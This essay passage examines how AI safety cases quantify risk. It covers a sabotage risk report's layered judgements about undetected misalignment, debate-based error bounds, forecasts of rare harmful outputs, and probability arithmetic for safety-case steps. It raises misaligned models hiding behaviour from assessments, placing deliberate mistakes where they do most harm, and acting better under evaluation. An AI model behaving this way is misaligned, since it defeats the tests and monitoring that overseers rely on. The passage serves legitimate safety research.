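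The argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 looks more like a Bayesian calculation, though it is made in words. One claim is about prior expectations, based on earlier models and training incentives. Another is about the results of the alignment assessment, and a further claim is that the model could not undermine that assessment. These correspond to a prior, new evidence, and an assumption the evidence depends on.

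The August 2026 report applies a similar structure to severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour pervasively but that Anthropic has not detected:

| Grounds | Kind of evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Record of earlier products | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Process evidence | Somewhat unlikely |
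| The training processes actually used | Process evidence | Somewhat unlikely |
| Alignment assessment | Mainly tests, with some monitoring of use | Unlikely |
| Overall | All of the above | Very unlikely |

The step from the first four judgements to the last is the hardest to check. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.09%. But if all four lines of evidence would fail together, for example because the model hides its behaviour well, the doubt could remain at 10%. "Very unlikely" might describe either result. Multiplying would also be wrong if each judgement already included the same initial confidence.

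### Forecasting failures that no test produced

Some researchers have tried to include a numerical error rate in the argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system trained through a game in which AI models argue with each other. The developer has to show that training has approximately reached an equilibrium of the game, that the system then makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases, and that this fraction will not exceed a limit, ε, during deployment. The developer must also show that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

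This last claim is much harder to support for an agent than for the pharmacy, because a misaligned agent could make its few mistakes where they do the most damage. If it takes a million actions and ε is one in 1,000, it may make 1,000 mistakes. If these were deliberate, they could do a great deal of harm, even though the same number of scattered slips might do little.

Tests may also be too small to reveal the worst behaviour. A model that has behaved well for thousands of users may behave badly once it has millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, tries to predict such behaviour from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is f(x) in the pharmacy calculation.

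A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, so researchers can calculate how likely a query is to produce a particular harmful answer without waiting for that answer to appear. Jones and colleagues take the highest of these elicitation probabilities in a test set and fit an extreme-value distribution, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods. They then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

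In an invented example, suppose the logarithm of the highest probability halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Highest chance that any one query produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 |

A tester who tried the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, and the zero-failure rule would apply as it does to any other failure-free record. The forecast uses the same 1,000 queries to predict that a million such queries will probably include one that often produces the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

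Like reliability growth models, the method still depends on the curve continuing in the same way. Jones and colleagues suggest that future work could test the fit of each curve, add uncertainty estimates, and cover more behaviours and more natural queries. They hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, so that developers can build test sets from earlier use or a small trial. Developers could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and update the forecast, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in what people ask.

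This could work well for the pharmacy. It is harder to apply to an agent, which can do harm through many sequences of actions, so there may be no single answer whose probability researchers can calculate. Evaluation awareness also affects the forecast. If a model behaves better on test queries, the curve describes only its behaviour in tests, however far the researchers extend it.

### Do numbers discipline judgement or disguise it?

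In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried attaching probabilities to a small part of a safety case. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down.

For illustration, they gave these steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and also assigned probabilities to four supporting claims about the reasoning. Multiplying all seven gave a confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method, subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1, gave a negative result, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% confidence by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. If a full safety case had 70 such parts, each would need about 99.93%.

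Overall confidence depends heavily on how the parts are related. For the three steps alone, it is at least 0.3 if we add up the doubts, 0.43 if the steps are independent, and 0.6 if the stronger steps always succeed whenever the weakest does. The choice between these assumptions can therefore double the answer, even when the estimates for each step stay the same. Barrett and colleagues point out that all three steps may depend on the same budget and people, so independence is doubtful.

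They still consider the exercise useful because it can show a developer which doubts matter most and when further work is no longer worthwhile, and because the arithmetic is simple enough for an executive to check. They found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying could improve the safety case. A developer who writes down 0.6 for the detection of new attacks has at least identified the weakest step, which a general assurance of low risk would not reveal.

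The argument against using the method is that a result such as 0.2 looks like a measurement but comes from seven judgements. The method also lets assessors make subjective adjustments to the results by hand. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities, with a published procedure so that others can reproduce the results. That would make the estimates more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

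Some doubts may be impossible to quantify defensibly. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out a type of attack that does not yet exist, so the safety case relies on monitoring to detect such attacks. If the monitoring might be too slow, the developer has to estimate how much harm an unknown attack could do before it is detected. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this difficulty is common with advanced AI, and suggest putting more emphasis on the ability to withstand and recover from unexpected harm.

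The objection about false precision is strongest for probabilities that no later observation could contradict. It is weaker for the pharmacy's failure rate and a forecast for the next million queries, because somebody can compare them with what happens. The 0.6 for detecting new attacks is between these cases. The developer could stage unfamiliar attacks and count how many the monitors detect within a day, but would still have to argue that real attacks will be similar.
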